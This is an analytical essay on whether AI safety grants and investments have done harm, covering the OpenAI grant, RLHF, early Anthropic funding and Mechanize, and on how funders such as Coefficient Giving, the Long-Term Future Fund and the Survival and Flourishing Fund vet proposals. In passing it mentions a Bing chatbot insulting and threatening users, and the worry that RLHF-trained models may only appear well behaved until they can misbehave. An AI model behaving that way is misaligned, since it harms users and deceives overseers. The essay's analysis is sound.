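FutureSearch's *Using forecasts to inform donation decisions* describes a set of automated forecasts for AI safety proposals. The forecasts cover one outcome per proposal and are based only on web research, without contacting the applicants. FutureSearch warns that a red flag gets too little attention if it barely changes the chance of that outcome. For example, a plan to publish dangerous information could get an excellent forecast because publishing is easy. FutureSearch therefore recommends further checks before anyone gives money.

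Funders could also forecast harm, for example by estimating the chance that an outside reviewer will conclude within three years that a grant made matters worse. They would need many such forecasts to learn anything from them. Suppose a funder puts the chance at 1% for every grant, when it is really 2%. Over 198 grants, the funder would expect about two harmful ones and see about four, which could easily be bad luck. Over 743 grants, it would expect about seven and see about fifteen, which would be hard to attribute to luck, provided the reviewer had recognised the harm.

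## AI safety projects said to have done harm

Nobody keeps a count of harmful AI safety projects, so arguments about them usually rely on a few well-known cases. The most familiar is a grant to OpenAI, which later released ChatGPT.

### The OpenAI grant

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy (2017) announced that it would give OpenAI, then a young nonprofit, $10 million a year for three years to spend as it liked. As part of the deal, Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board and became responsible, with one other director, for overseeing its safety and governance work.

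Open Philanthropy thought its grant to OpenAI would probably do some good by itself, but its case for the grant depended on the influence it would gain there. If very capable AI arrived within 20 years, Open Philanthropy expected OpenAI to matter far more than groups that worked only on reducing risk. Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week and argue for more alignment research.

Open Philanthropy vetted its $30 million grant to OpenAI. Its staff visited OpenAI's office, talked to its leaders, and consulted other AI labs, safety organisations and technical advisers. But two of those advisers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, worked at OpenAI and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy disclosed these relationships. It knew that most of OpenAI's work was making AI more capable, but in its published reasoning it did not consider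 whether the grant might speed up that work.

OpenAI created a for-profit arm in 2019, took $1 billion from Microsoft and released ChatGPT in November 2022. By then Karnofsky had left the board because Daniela Amodei, now his wife, had helped found a competitor, Anthropic. In November 2023 the board dismissed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, but he returned within days. The directors most closely associated with AI safety soon lost their seats. Critics say the grant brought very little influence, made OpenAI look more responsible than it was, encouraged safety-minded people to work there, and helped pay for faster AI development.

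How much the money sped anything up depends on what OpenAI would have done without it. OpenAI spent roughly $32 million in 2017, so $10 million a year was a substantial contribution. In the forum discussion *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, someone who had reread messages from 2016 and talked to Karnofsky put the chance that OpenAI would never have started without the grant at "effectively 0%". It would more probably have run short of money sooner and created its for-profit arm before 2019, or its other donors would have given more. In the first case, the grant may even have delayed OpenAI's turn to commercial investors.

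A critic replied that this kind of research is partly luck, and compared it to paying $1 million for each draw from an urn in which 1% of the balls are breakthroughs. In that comparison, $100 million from other sources would have given OpenAI a 63% chance of at least one breakthrough, and another $30 million would have raised that to 73%. But OpenAI's original backers had pledged up to $1 billion. If all of that had really been available, a breakthrough would have been almost certain with or without the grant. The grant's defender also disliked the comparison, having seen investors put up money for much smaller milestones while on the board of another AI lab.

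In a January 2023 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century*, Karnofsky agreed that faster AI progress is bad, other things being equal, but did not accept that OpenAI had done more harm than good. He thought OpenAI was probably more worried about the dangers than whatever company would have taken its place. He also considered the grant separately from the company, and said much of the grant's purpose was to gain a role in OpenAI's early decisions.

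That distinction is sound, because a grant can do good even if the company it funds does harm. Suppose OpenAI does 1,000 units of harm, and the grant made it 1% bigger, adding 10 units. If Karnofsky's presence made the company 2% less harmful, it prevented 20 units, and the grant did good on balance. If his presence had no effect, the grant did 10 units of harm. Both effects are tiny fractions of the company's total harm, so people who agree about nearly everything else can still disagree about whether the grant did good or harm. Karnofsky was speaking ten months before the board failed to remove Altman, and the case for lasting influence is weaker now.

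Closer vetting might well have improved the terms. An evaluator could have asked what one or two directors could do against a determined chief executive, and who would take the board seat if Karnofsky had to give it up. It is less clear that more vetting would have stopped the grant. Yudkowsky (2025), in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, blames the funder's mistaken beliefs about how soon advanced AI would arrive and how likely it was to end in ruin, though he invited readers to contradict him. If he is right, another month investigating OpenAI would not have changed the decision, because the error was in what the evaluators already believed about AI. A reviewer with different beliefs about AI and no friends at OpenAI would have been more useful.

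### Training models from human feedback

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers and say which they prefer. A second model learns to predict these preferences, and the original model is then trained to give answers that the second model scores highly. Christiano started writing about RLHF in 2015 and worked on it at OpenAI from 2017 until early 2021, so Open Philanthropy's grant covered much of the same period.

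He expected the simple version to run into trouble, because people can't reliably judge the consequences of complicated actions and a model might behave well only until it has a chance to misbehave. But most researchers he talked to thought that training on expensive human judgments was impractical, so they had little interest in how it might fail later. He wanted to get the basic method working so that people could study its failures and build better methods on it, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge.

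By 2019 his colleagues had made RLHF work on language models, and others then used it in a product, ChatGPT. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users within two months of its release.

Christiano defended the research in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He guessed that his work at OpenAI, including some on early language models, had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent and brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. He argued that somebody would have developed RLHF anyway and that cruder methods worked nearly as well. He also argued that holding it back would have led people to underestimate language models, making progress slower for a while and then more abrupt. He thought safety researchers would do most of their useful work on systems close to the dangerous ones, and he preferred that those systems arrive gradually.

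Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, thought this badly understated the effect. He attributed most of ChatGPT's success to RLHF, and estimated that ChatGPT alone had done as much for AI capabilities as $10 billion of extra investment, partly by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft. Christiano answered that people hadn't noticed how good language models already were until they could use one in a free chat window. He thought a model trained on examples of good conversations, instead of with RLHF, would have made much the same impression.

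Habryka and Christiano turned out to be closer than they first seemed. Habryka counted investment in AI very broadly, at $200 billion to $500 billion a year, so his figure of $10 billion was an increase of 2–5%. Christiano was willing to accept that, and guessed it would bring very advanced AI forward by one to two weeks. Habryka replied that this money was aimed more directly at advanced AI than most, and hastened it perhaps three to five times as much, which would make it three to ten weeks. He also saw a smaller chance that ChatGPT had changed the race between companies much more than this.

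Soon afterwards Microsoft released a Bing chatbot that insulted and threatened some of its users. One outsider guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. Habryka took this as evidence that RLHF made the difference between a product people would pay for and one they wouldn't. It is some evidence, but the guess may be wrong, and the chatbot could have behaved badly for other reasons.

Another critic argued that if companies would have developed RLHF anyway, safety researchers achieved nothing by developing it, and if not, they are to blame for the commercial boom. Christiano replied that nearly all research works by making something happen sooner. If RLHF arrived a year early, the world got both an extra year of safety research based on it and an extra year of commercial use. How replaceable the researchers were mostly affects the size of both effects, and has much less bearing on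 which is larger.

A funder vetting this work in 2017 could have foreseen the commercial risk. Habryka says he spent two years warning people that RLHF would remove an obstacle to selling AI. He recalls, though he says he may be wrong, that Christiano thought a large effect unlikely because more people who wanted to build better products would have been working on RLHF if it were so valuable. Vetting would have revealed this disagreement but not resolved it. Christiano himself says that improving RLHF is not automatically good. A funder can at least ask for the argument he says each project needs, which is that it deals with an important failure.

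### When safety research hastens deployment

The earlier argument about false assurance, that safety research can persuade a developer to release a dangerous system, holds only under certain conditions. Let p be the chance that a developer releases a system and r the chance of disaster if it does, so that the overall chance of disaster is p × r. Suppose research lowers r from r₀ to r₁ but raises p from p₀ to p₁. It makes disaster more likely only if

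p₁ ÷ p₀ > r₀ ÷ r₁

Research that halves the danger of a release does net harm only if it more than doubles the chance of release. That is impossible if the developer was already more likely than not to go ahead. Research that cuts the danger by only a tenth can do net harm much more easily, because raising the chance of release from 50% to 56% is enough.

So the argument holds only if the developer would otherwise have held the system back, the research persuades it to release the system while removing little of the danger, and the developer wouldn't have done the research itself. The formula leaves out the good the system might do and the chance that a less careful competitor releases something worse in the meantime.

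Some developers do delay releases for safety reasons. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said on 30 November 2026 that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Under such a policy, progress on safety brings the next release closer by design.

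When a developer is going to release a system sooner or later, the harm from an earlier release depends on how much preparation time the world loses. Suppose an extra year of preparation would cut the risk of disaster by a tenth. Losing one week would then raise the risk by about 0.2% in relative terms, and losing ten weeks would raise it by about 2%. RLHF would then have been worth doing if it made AI more than about 2% safer, even if it took away ten weeks of preparation, the most that Habryka's multiplier implies.

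How many weeks were lost therefore matters less than whether RLHF helps with dangerous systems at all. Someone who thinks it only teaches models to look well behaved will see no benefit in it, and will consider even one lost week too many. Christiano accepts that if the whole approach were hopeless, that would be a powerful argument against the research, but he doesn't think anyone has shown that it is.

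### Early investment in Anthropic

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and set up the company in 2021. People interviewed for Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups* (2023) said the founders did so partly because they thought OpenAI was not focused enough on safety. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who gives much of his money to AI safety, led a first funding round of $124 million. EA Forum's *Anthropic* lists Dustin Moskovitz and the Center for Emerging Risk Research among the other investors. The investors could get back many times what they put in.

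Tallinn told Semafor that he had liked the idea of a company focused on safety but had also worried about "proliferation", since another competitor might make everyone move faster. He wanted somebody he trusted on the board and argued for Luke Muehlhauser. His general aim in AI had been to displace investors who didn't care about the danger.

By April 2023 he thought this plan had failed. Neither Anthropic nor the other labs he had funded would sign an open letter calling for a six-month pause. He still considered Anthropic far more careful than its rivals, but was not sure anyone should be building such systems.

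He has nevertheless kept to a policy of investing in AI and spending the proceeds on AI safety. He argues that prominent founders can easily raise money elsewhere, so his refusal would change little. Investing in AI also gives him the most to donate if AI advances quickly, which is when the money is most needed. The returns can be enormous. Anthropic's first funding round valued it at about $1 billion, and Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*, put its initial stock market value at $1.5 trillion. Even if later rounds had cut an early investor's share by two thirds, each $1 million invested in that first round would have become about $500 million.

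The policy works only if the investor can sell in time. Tallinn concedes that he has had trouble turning his startup stakes into cash, and that the plan works badly if very powerful AI arrives soon. Anthropic's stock market listing makes this less of a problem once early investors are free to sell.

Wei Dai, a cryptographer who has written about AI risk for decades, turned down an invitation to invest in the same round. He didn't want to suggest that starting another AI company was a good idea, or to become biased in the company's favour. Others who share his view say that early money is much harder to replace than later money. They also say that many of Anthropic's first employees joined because people worried about AI seemed to approve of it, and that investors find it hard to publicly criticise a company they have invested in.

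Tallinn thinks the founders could probably have raised the money elsewhere, perhaps on better terms. He finds it plausible that having investors known for their concern about safety helped with early recruitment, but he isn't sure. If it did, the endorsement may have mattered more than the money, and an investor can't dismiss the harm from an endorsement by pointing out that venture capitalists also had plenty of money.

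The objections grew louder as Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) announced a protest on 18 November, the day before trading began. *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first, and of quietly weakening its safety pledges. More than 1,000 people signed it within a week, including both Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and wants AI development to stop, and Guillaume Verdon, who is best known for advocating faster development.

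People who signed distrust Anthropic, but they don't necessarily think that the world would be safer if OpenAI and Google had one fewer competitor, or that Tallinn's money was decisive. Twelve days later, Anthropic decided to pause releases, as investors worried about safety would have hoped, though a company can keep building models without releasing them.

More vetting would probably not have changed Tallinn's decision. He had already identified the main danger, and he discussed the investment at the time with Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two of the people most likely to object. If the investment was a mistake, the case looks more like the unilateralist's curse, because Dai's refusal could not stop a round that others were willing to fund. If safety-minded investors had agreed to stay out, the company would have lost their endorsement but might still have raised the money. They might have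 achieved more by insisting on binding conditions, such as real voting power over the release of new models, while the company still wanted their endorsement.

### Mechanize

Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI, gets much of its funding from Open Philanthropy. In April 2025 three of its researchers, Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, announced a company called Mechanize. It planned to build simulated workplaces and tests in which AI systems could learn to do people's jobs, with the goal of automating the whole economy. Fortune quoted the company's estimate of its potential market, the roughly $60 trillion that the world's workers earn each year. It also quoted Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, calling Besiroglu a traitor.

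Some critics also said that Open Philanthropy had in effect paid for a startup. When one reader asked for evidence, the only answer was that the founders had worked at Epoch, a nonprofit Open Philanthropy funded. The founders said they would make no substantial use of tests, data or tools from their earlier jobs. But they did bring their expertise and reputations, which grants to Epoch had helped them build.

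They also deny that the company is harmful. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that their critics accuse them of helping to destroy the world but have not agreed on a standard argument they could answer. The first accusations came within days of the launch, so they concerned what Mechanize intended to do and are little evidence of how much it has sped AI up.

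Vetting Epoch probably wouldn't have prevented this, because a funder can't stop a grantee's staff from resigning. A funder can ask who will own the grantee's data and whether its tests might show AI companies what to improve next, as some people complain Epoch's mathematics benchmark does. It could also avoid researchers who are relaxed about AI risk, but a forecasting group made up entirely of worried people would be less trustworthy, and Epoch's forecasts are the main reason to fund it.

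### Judging a decision by its outcome

In each of these disputes, the supposed harm is that powerful AI arrives sooner or that more companies race to build it. Nobody can observe a world in which OpenAI had $30 million less, or in which Anthropic's founders had to rely on ordinary investors, so each side has to estimate what would have happened and decide how bad a few weeks or one more competitor would be. Christiano and Habryka both want to prevent a disaster, know the technology well and gave numerical estimates, but they still disagreed about whether RLHF did more good than harm.

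Knowing what happened next makes the disagreement harder to judge because of hindsight bias, the tendency to think, once something has happened, that one could have seen it coming. Suppose an evaluator in 2017 gave OpenAI a 10% chance of setting off a commercial race. After watching the race, readers may find that figure absurd, although events with a 10% chance happen one time in ten. If another evaluator had said 50%, the race would make her five times as credible, relative to the first, as she was before, but it wouldn't show that the first was careless.

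Records from the time are the best protection against this bias, but they are incomplete. Some people did criticise the OpenAI grant in 2017. But Tallinn described his fear of proliferation in 2023, two years after he invested, and the earliest public comment Dai can find about his refusal is from the same year. Open Philanthropy's grant page is valuable because it recorded what the funder expected. Open Philanthropy also promised an in-depth review after three years, to ask whether OpenAI had become a force for reducing risk. In May 2026 the reader who criticised the grant in reply to lukeprog was still asking for a public account of what had gone wrong.

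Famous cases also can't show how common harm is. If critics publicised the four most alarming of 1,000 AI safety projects, the public would hear about four cases whether ten of the projects had done harm or 200. Projects connected with well-known companies are also much more likely to become notorious than a training programme that drew good researchers into useless work. Only one of these four disputes is about an ordinary decision to approve or reject a grant.

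The cases are more informative about how large a harm could be than about how often harm happens. If the critics are right about even one of them, a few tens of millions of dollars, or a few researchers' salaries, changed the timing of a technology that affects everyone. To learn how often that happens, someone would have to investigate a random sample of grants for harm, including grants nobody has disputed.

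## How AI safety funders vet, and what they say limits them

Nobody has investigated a random sample of grants for harm, so for now the main chance to catch a harmful AI safety project is when a funder decides whether to pay for it. Funders decide in very different ways, and the differences that matter most for catching harm are how many people can approve a grant on their own and how many can stop one.

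### Who can approve a grant and who can stop it

Several people usually have to agree before Coefficient Giving makes a grant. Its *Grantmaking Process* explains that an investigator finds a possible grantee and writes a short note for senior colleagues. If they think the idea is worth pursuing, the investigator typically spends one to three months on it, and the grantee spends about 20 hours answering questions. The investigator then writes a fuller case, which a manager and senior leaders accept or reject, often within two weeks. An outside partner such as Good Ventures does the final legal checks. More than 99.5% of grants that reach this stage go ahead, and grantees asked to cancel or postpone most of the others.

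Since anyone in the approval chain can stop a grant, Coefficient Giving is more likely to miss a good project than to fund a harmful one. In the earlier model, requiring approval from two independent evaluators lets through 2.5% of projects worth −1 and rejects 29% of projects worth +1.

The leaders' review protects less than it appears to, because they rely on the investigator's written case. A former Coefficient Giving grantmaker described a big part of the job as arguing for good projects to people who had no time to investigate them. If the investigator has overlooked a danger, those people probably will too.

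Some grants get even less scrutiny. Certain senior staff can make "discretionary" grants from a small pool of money without the standard approval. Investigators also increasingly write the case for projects they helped to start. A colleague who did not help start the project would be better placed to look for harm.

The Long-Term Future Fund averages its managers' scores instead. One manager studies each application and scores it from −5 to +5, and other managers may add their own scores. The fund makes the grant if the average is above a threshold, which was once between 2.0 and 2.5 and later rose to 2.9. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund describes almost the same system in *Our grantmaking process*, with a threshold of about 2.5 to 3.

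When the fund averages its managers' scores, one strong objection can outweigh several supporters. If four managers give a project +4 and a fifth gives it −5, the average is 2.2 and the fund turns it down. The fund also turns down a project that one manager scores +5 and two others score +1, so it is likely to miss hits that only one person recognises. But if two managers give +5 and a third gives −1, the average is 3.0 and the grant goes ahead, even if the third has noticed a danger that the others missed. If only one manager scores an application, that manager decides alone.

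If any manager who suspected harm could block a grant, the fund might reject nearly every project. One fund manager has said that few actions meant to improve the long-term future are more than 60 to 70% likely to do good on balance. If a project has a 65% chance of doing good and a 35% chance of doing equal harm, the possible harm cancels more than half of the expected benefit. With the same odds, harm twice as large as the good would make the expected value slightly negative. A manager who holds this view has to ask whether a project's potential harm is unusually likely or large, because nearly any project might do some harm.

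The fund's managers have also had to make many more decisions. A former chair's *Reflections on my time on the Long Term Future Fund* reports that the fund received 211 applications in 2020 and funded 34. Between March 2022 and March 2023 it received 878 and funded 263, so the share it funded rose from 16% to 30%. The increase doesn't prove vetting became less strict, since the applications may have improved or the fund may have had more money.

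### How one enthusiast can carry a project

The Survival and Flourishing Fund advises mainly Jaan Tallinn, an early Anthropic investor, on which grants to make, and expected to distribute $20 million to $40 million in 2026. The fund designed its system, the S-Process, to let different evaluators, called recommenders, back different projects without voting.

Each recommender estimates how much good a project would do with its first dollar and with each further dollar. These marginal values usually fall as a project gets more money. An algorithm then goes through the recommenders in turn, each time giving some money to the project that the current recommender values most (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023). The recommenders discuss the results and revise their estimates. Tallinn separately sets how much he values deferring to each recommender, and can adjust the final amounts.

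Suppose two recommenders, Ruth and Omar, each have $200,000 to give away in steps of $100,000. They assign these values:

| Project | Ruth: first $100,000 | Ruth: second $100,000 | Omar: first $100,000 | Omar: second $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training programme | 8 | 5 | 6 | 3 |
| Unusual theory project | 0 | 0 | 10 | 7 |

Ruth gives both of her $100,000 steps to the training programme, and Omar gives both of his to the theory project. Each project gets $200,000, although Ruth thinks the theory project is worthless. The theory project would get nothing if both recommenders had to agree.

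If Ruth thinks the project is dangerous, she can try to change Omar's mind or publicly disendorse the grant, but only Tallinn can take away money that Omar has given. The most enthusiastic recommender also tends to decide a grant's size, by topping it up to the amount he or she prefers.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round shows how much difference this makes. It had twelve recommenders, with six on a main track and three each on tracks for "freedom" and "fairness". The *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists $1,014,000 for a research group, Principles of Intelligence, of which $1,002,000 came from the three freedom recommenders. They also provided 97% of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's $1.6 million, but that is a weaker example because its leader, Nate Soares, was one of the six main recommenders and presumably could not fund it himself.

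The fund also created a simulated recommender that used the average of everyone's values. It directed $3.58 million, about a tenth of the total, and tended to help projects that many people liked moderately. For example, it provided $676,000 of the $919,000 for the research organisation FAR AI.

Public disendorsements were rare. At least two recommenders disendorsed a $667,000 recommendation for the company Ovelle Bio, and one disendorsed a $30,000 recommendation for Zig Zag Technology. The announcement marks both with asterisks but gives no reasons, so other donors can't tell whether the objectors thought the projects were harmful or just a waste of money.

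The Survival and Flourishing Fund lets trusted volunteers called speculators make grants before the main round, so that money goes out faster. Each speculator has their own budget, which later adjustments can increase. One speculator's approval also guarantees that an application will be considered in the main round. In 2025 the Secure AI Project kept a $520,000 award from speculators even though the recommenders later settled on $383,000.

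The S-Process is therefore good at finding projects that only one person appreciates, but it is more likely than an average or a chain of approvals to fund something harmful. There is some evidence that funding projects on the strength of one person's support can work. At ARPA-E, the US government's energy research agency, programme directors sometimes fund proposals that reviewers scored poorly, especially if the reviewers disagreed and at least one strongly supported the proposal. Those projects did as well on average as the others by short-term measures, but such measures would not show whether any of them did harm.

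The S-Process also depends on recommenders having time to notice a danger. In the essay *SFF is very suboptimal*, one of the 2026 recommenders complains that they had far too little. They had about 200 proposals, up from about 120 the year before. The fund told them to expect 30 hours of work and required them to form opinions on at least 50 proposals. Even if they spent none of those hours in meetings or skimming the other proposals, they would have at most 36 minutes for each opinion. The work took much longer than 30 hours, and the recommender still thinks he read no application in full. Recommenders often used AI summaries.

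Some recommenders also seem to have misunderstood the numbers they were entering. One experienced recommender's figures implied that no applicant could do any good with more than $1.7 million. He changed some of them after the author objected. But a participant who thought he might be the recommender described said the figures made more sense in context.

The fund's staff corrected several of the essay's claims and said they do interview users, though they would like to do more of it. The author thinks the fund does substantial good, and that its decisions probably achieve more than half of what a better system could with the same budget.

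Manifund's regranting programme gives individuals their own budgets and reviews their choices only lightly. It is the fastest of these procedures and the least likely to miss a project that one well-informed person believes in, but it is also the most exposed to the unilateralist's curse. Manifund can stop a grant, but its light review will catch only fairly obvious harms.

In 2026 donors could also read public reviews of projects on the website grantmaking.ai. Such reviews don't approve or stop anything, so each donor still decides alone. They can prevent mistakes donors make because they lack information that others have, but if many donors follow one confident review, its mistakes will spread.

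### Projects that another funder had refused

Independent funders are most likely to make a mistake when they don't know someone else has already looked at a project. A manager of the Long-Term Future Fund has described several such cases, with details changed to hide who was involved. Other funders or private donors later paid for many of the projects.

One academic proposed what looked like a new line of safety research. None of the fund's managers knew the subject, so one of them asked a respected scientist in a neighbouring field, who said the work was common there. Another application was full of fashionable terms and had endorsements from people in the field. After reading it closely, the managers could not see how it differed from ordinary research on making AI more capable.

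Other cases depended on the applicant. One applicant had received an earlier grant, produced nothing and given no explanation. Another funder warned about a project leader's professional competence, which was a serious problem because the work was in a sensitive area. The manager looked into rumours about a third applicant and decided not to recommend funding. Evidence that might lead to such a decision included plagiarism, faked data and broken contracts.

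Some donors told a fund manager that they had supported projects because they were confident the fund would also do so, but more slowly. In several cases, the fund had already rejected the project.

The manager also described a case where caution turned out to be unnecessary. He investigated a promising application further because he had minor worries about the applicant's history. Before he finished, another funder paid for the project, apparently without making the same checks. When he followed up later, he was reasonably sure that none of his worries had come true. He took this as a warning that too much caution can have downsides or even do net harm.

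One good outcome doesn't show the worries were unreasonable, because if a warning sign leads to trouble in one case out of five, no trouble will follow in the other four. The fund would have to follow up many such cases to learn which warning signs are worth the delay. The examples also can't show how common harmful projects are, because the manager chose them partly to illustrate possible harm. He said the fund mostly rejects projects because it doesn't expect the results to justify the cost.

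The fund has several reasons for not publishing its rejections. Some of its information is private. Explaining each decision takes time, and criticising small applicants in public can look like bullying. Other funders might treat a subjective judgment as settled, so one mistaken rejection could lead to many. Good applicants might not apply if a rejection could become public.

These are good reasons not to publish refusals, but most of them apply less to a private conversation between two funders. Often the other funder doesn't ask. After reading the examples, someone who helps run Manifund said he was a little more inclined to check with the Long-Term Future Fund and others, but wasn't sure the problem deserved much of Manifund's effort.

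### Whether grantmakers are the bottleneck

Checking with other funders takes time, and funders have said for years that they don't have enough. In 2019 the forum post *EA is vetting-constrained* argued that effective altruism had billions of dollars and many talented people looking for work, but too few grantmakers to connect the two. Its author, who stayed anonymous to protect projects seeking funding, estimated that at least 10 to 20 new organisations could make good use of more money.

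The post described one startup that contacted at least four funders. Three deferred to the fourth, which postponed its decision twice and then did not reply. At one point the fourth funder said it lacked the capacity to review the application properly. Another startup reached the interview stage before a funder told it that nobody there had the expertise to judge its work, so the funder relied heavily on references. The author suspected that overworked funders chose established organisations because they were safer choices.

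Grantmakers partly disagreed. A manager of the EA Meta Fund, which supported projects to strengthen effective altruism itself, said it had received fewer applications than expected and had time to vet more. The fund accepted about a quarter of the applications it received. About half were clearly not good enough, and looking further into the borderline ones usually confirmed the manager's first impression. The manager thought the fund needed to find and mentor more founders. A year later, it was still receiving only about 12 applications per round.

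An Open Philanthropy grantmaker thought the post was roughly right but that vetting was only part of the problem. In their view, funders had already made the easy grants, and the remaining ideas often needed advice, a clearer plan or a stronger team. The grantmaker suspected that lowering the funding bar would be bad for the world but could not easily explain why. Another reader thought senior experts' time was the scarcest resource, since grantmakers had to consult them about complicated proposals. Someone else replied that venture capitalists often judge companies without being leading experts.

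Luke Muehlhauser revived the argument in a May 2026 forum post under the name lukeprog. He argued that when Coefficient Giving hired one grantmaker fewer, the $30 million or more that person would have granted in their first year usually went unspent for another year. A former colleague has recalled that plausible proposals were rejected or left waiting because nobody had time to evaluate them.

Scott Alexander replied by pointing to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which hires temporary evaluators who spend a month or two on their decisions and move millions of dollars. If this works, he asked, why couldn't Coefficient Giving do the same? And if it does more harm than good, shouldn't the fund stop?

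Lukeprog answered that a promising group might still need money because it wanted a wider range of funders, or because his staff had no time to look at it again. He sometimes had private information that made him doubt a group the other fund had supported. He also expected his new employees to spend much of their time on strategy and creating organisations, which takes far longer than judging applications. Another reader pointed out that Coefficient Giving had already funded almost all of the five groups Alexander had named, most of them within the past year.

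A light process can also do good on balance and still be worse than a careful one. Suppose two funders each consider the same 100 projects from cause A in the earlier examples. One vets them all this year with an accuracy of 0.25 and gains 103 units. The other vets with an accuracy of 0.5 but has time for only 50 projects this year and 50 next year, and gains 123 units, less whatever the second 50 lose by waiting. The careful funder does better unless a year's delay destroys more than about a third of the value of those second 50. People who expect very powerful AI within a few years may well think a delay would destroy that much.

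Marcus Abramovitch questioned whether grantmakers were scarce. He estimated that about 1,400 people worked full-time on AI safety and about 50 were full-time grantmakers, or 28 workers for each grantmaker. If a typical organisation has ten employees, that is only about three organisations per grantmaker. Many of those workers are at AI companies or in government and need no grants, and renewing an established group's grant should take less time than making a new one.

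A Coefficient Giving grantmaker, speaking personally, thought 1,400 was too low. She also thought Abramovitch should count people who could work on AI safety if they had funding, because much of her organisation's effort goes into bringing new people into the field. Abramovitch was not convinced, and replied that if there is more money than good projects, perhaps some grantmakers should run projects themselves. Another reader thought AI safety had rather few grantmakers compared with fields such as space technology, where an application can run to 75 pages.

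Abramovitch's figure suggests that a shortage of projects is at least part of the problem. If Coefficient Giving's expected $1 billion went only to those 1,400 people, each would get about $714,000. Some projects have large computing bills, and the true number of workers may be much higher, but it would be hard to spend that much well without creating new projects. Aaron Scher, another commenter, argued that the value of extra grantmakers therefore depends on how well funders can create good organisations. He had not seen enough evidence to be confident that they can.

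Coefficient Giving may also be short of people who can train and supervise grantmakers. It received more than 1,500 applications for these and similar roles, according to a rejection email one applicant posted. Lukeprog said it keeps its hiring bar high partly because managers have little time. Several readers replied that it should hire more managers or accept slightly weaker candidates rather than leave millions of dollars unspent.

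One reader asked why funders didn't investigate less thoroughly. Julian Hazell, who had recently left Coefficient Giving for another funder, replied in June 2026 that AI safety funders were already requiring less rigorous investigations than a year earlier, though he stressed that this was only his impression.

Whether that is a mistake depends on which checks funders skip. They lose little by spending less time predicting whether a good research group will do slightly better or worse than expected. But if they don't call a previous funder, or don't ask what a team plans to publish, they could let through the few projects that do great harm.

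### What the proposed remedies could reveal about harm

Funders could tell each other which projects they have refused. After lukeprog listed the reasons a good group might still need money, one reader suggested that Coefficient Giving tell the Survival and Flourishing Fund which reason applied to each applicant.

The reason for a refusal can be much more informative about harm than the refusal itself. Suppose 5% of projects are harmful, and a funder turns down 90% of those and 70% of the others. Learning that the funder refused a project raises the chance that it is harmful only from 5% to about 6%. Now suppose the funder also marks some refusals "possible harm", covering half of all harmful projects and 2% of the others. A project with that mark has about a 57% chance of being harmful.

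Even then, 43% of the marked projects would be harmless, so funders should respond to a mark with a phone call, not an automatic refusal. When people apply, funders could ask for permission to share such warnings. The Survival and Flourishing Fund already asks applicants how it may share their information, and it doesn't pass on its evaluations without their consent.

Outside reviewers can notice dangers that a funder's own staff don't know to look for. The Long-Term Future Fund's examples show that one conversation with the right scientist can add a lot. A biologist might recognise that a harmless-looking experiment would teach people how to make a virus more dangerous, and a former legislator might see that a campaign would alienate the committee it needed to persuade. But in a small field, the people who know a subject best may be the applicant's friends or competitors. Outside reviewers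 also won't know about an applicant's past conduct unless somebody tells them.

Public reviews like those on grantmaking.ai could let people outside the field point out harms that its funders all overlook. They are less suited to accusations about a person, or to dangers that the review itself would help spread. A reviewer who fears a lawsuit or a quarrel may say nothing. Donors should therefore not take the lack of a public warning as evidence that a project is safe.

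An AI evaluator such as Manival could make a first check of every application. If 20 of 1,000 proposals were seriously harmful, and the evaluator flagged 80% of those and 10% of the others, people would have to look closely at 114 proposals, including 16 of the 20 harmful ones. Those rates are invented, but a funder could estimate the real ones by adding test proposals whose dangers it already knows.

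An AI evaluator would work best where the evidence is in the proposal or in published work. It might have identified the supposedly new research that was already common in its field. It would probably have missed an applicant's failure to deliver on an earlier grant, or another funder's private comments, unless funders gave it their records. Applicants could also learn to write proposals that it rated highly. And if every funder used the same evaluator, they could all miss the same danger.

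In 2026, FutureSearch made automated forecasts of whether 18 proposed projects would succeed. Such forecasts could help a donor avoid teams that are likely to fail, but 18 proposals are too few to test whether anyone can predict harm. If 5% of such projects were harmful, there would be a 40% chance that none of the 18 was.

The forecasts would be more useful for finding harm if they also estimated the chance that success would be good for the world. Suppose success would do either 100 units of good or 100 units of harm. A campaign with a 90% chance of success and a 55% chance that its goal is good has an expected value of 0.9 × (55 − 45), or 9 units. Another with a 50% chance of success and an 80% chance that its goal is good has an expected value of 0.5 × (80 − 20), or 30 units. A donor who saw only the chances of success would choose the first campaign, despite its lower expected value.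 Estimates of whether success would be good are harder to check, though, because they aren't about a clear milestone.
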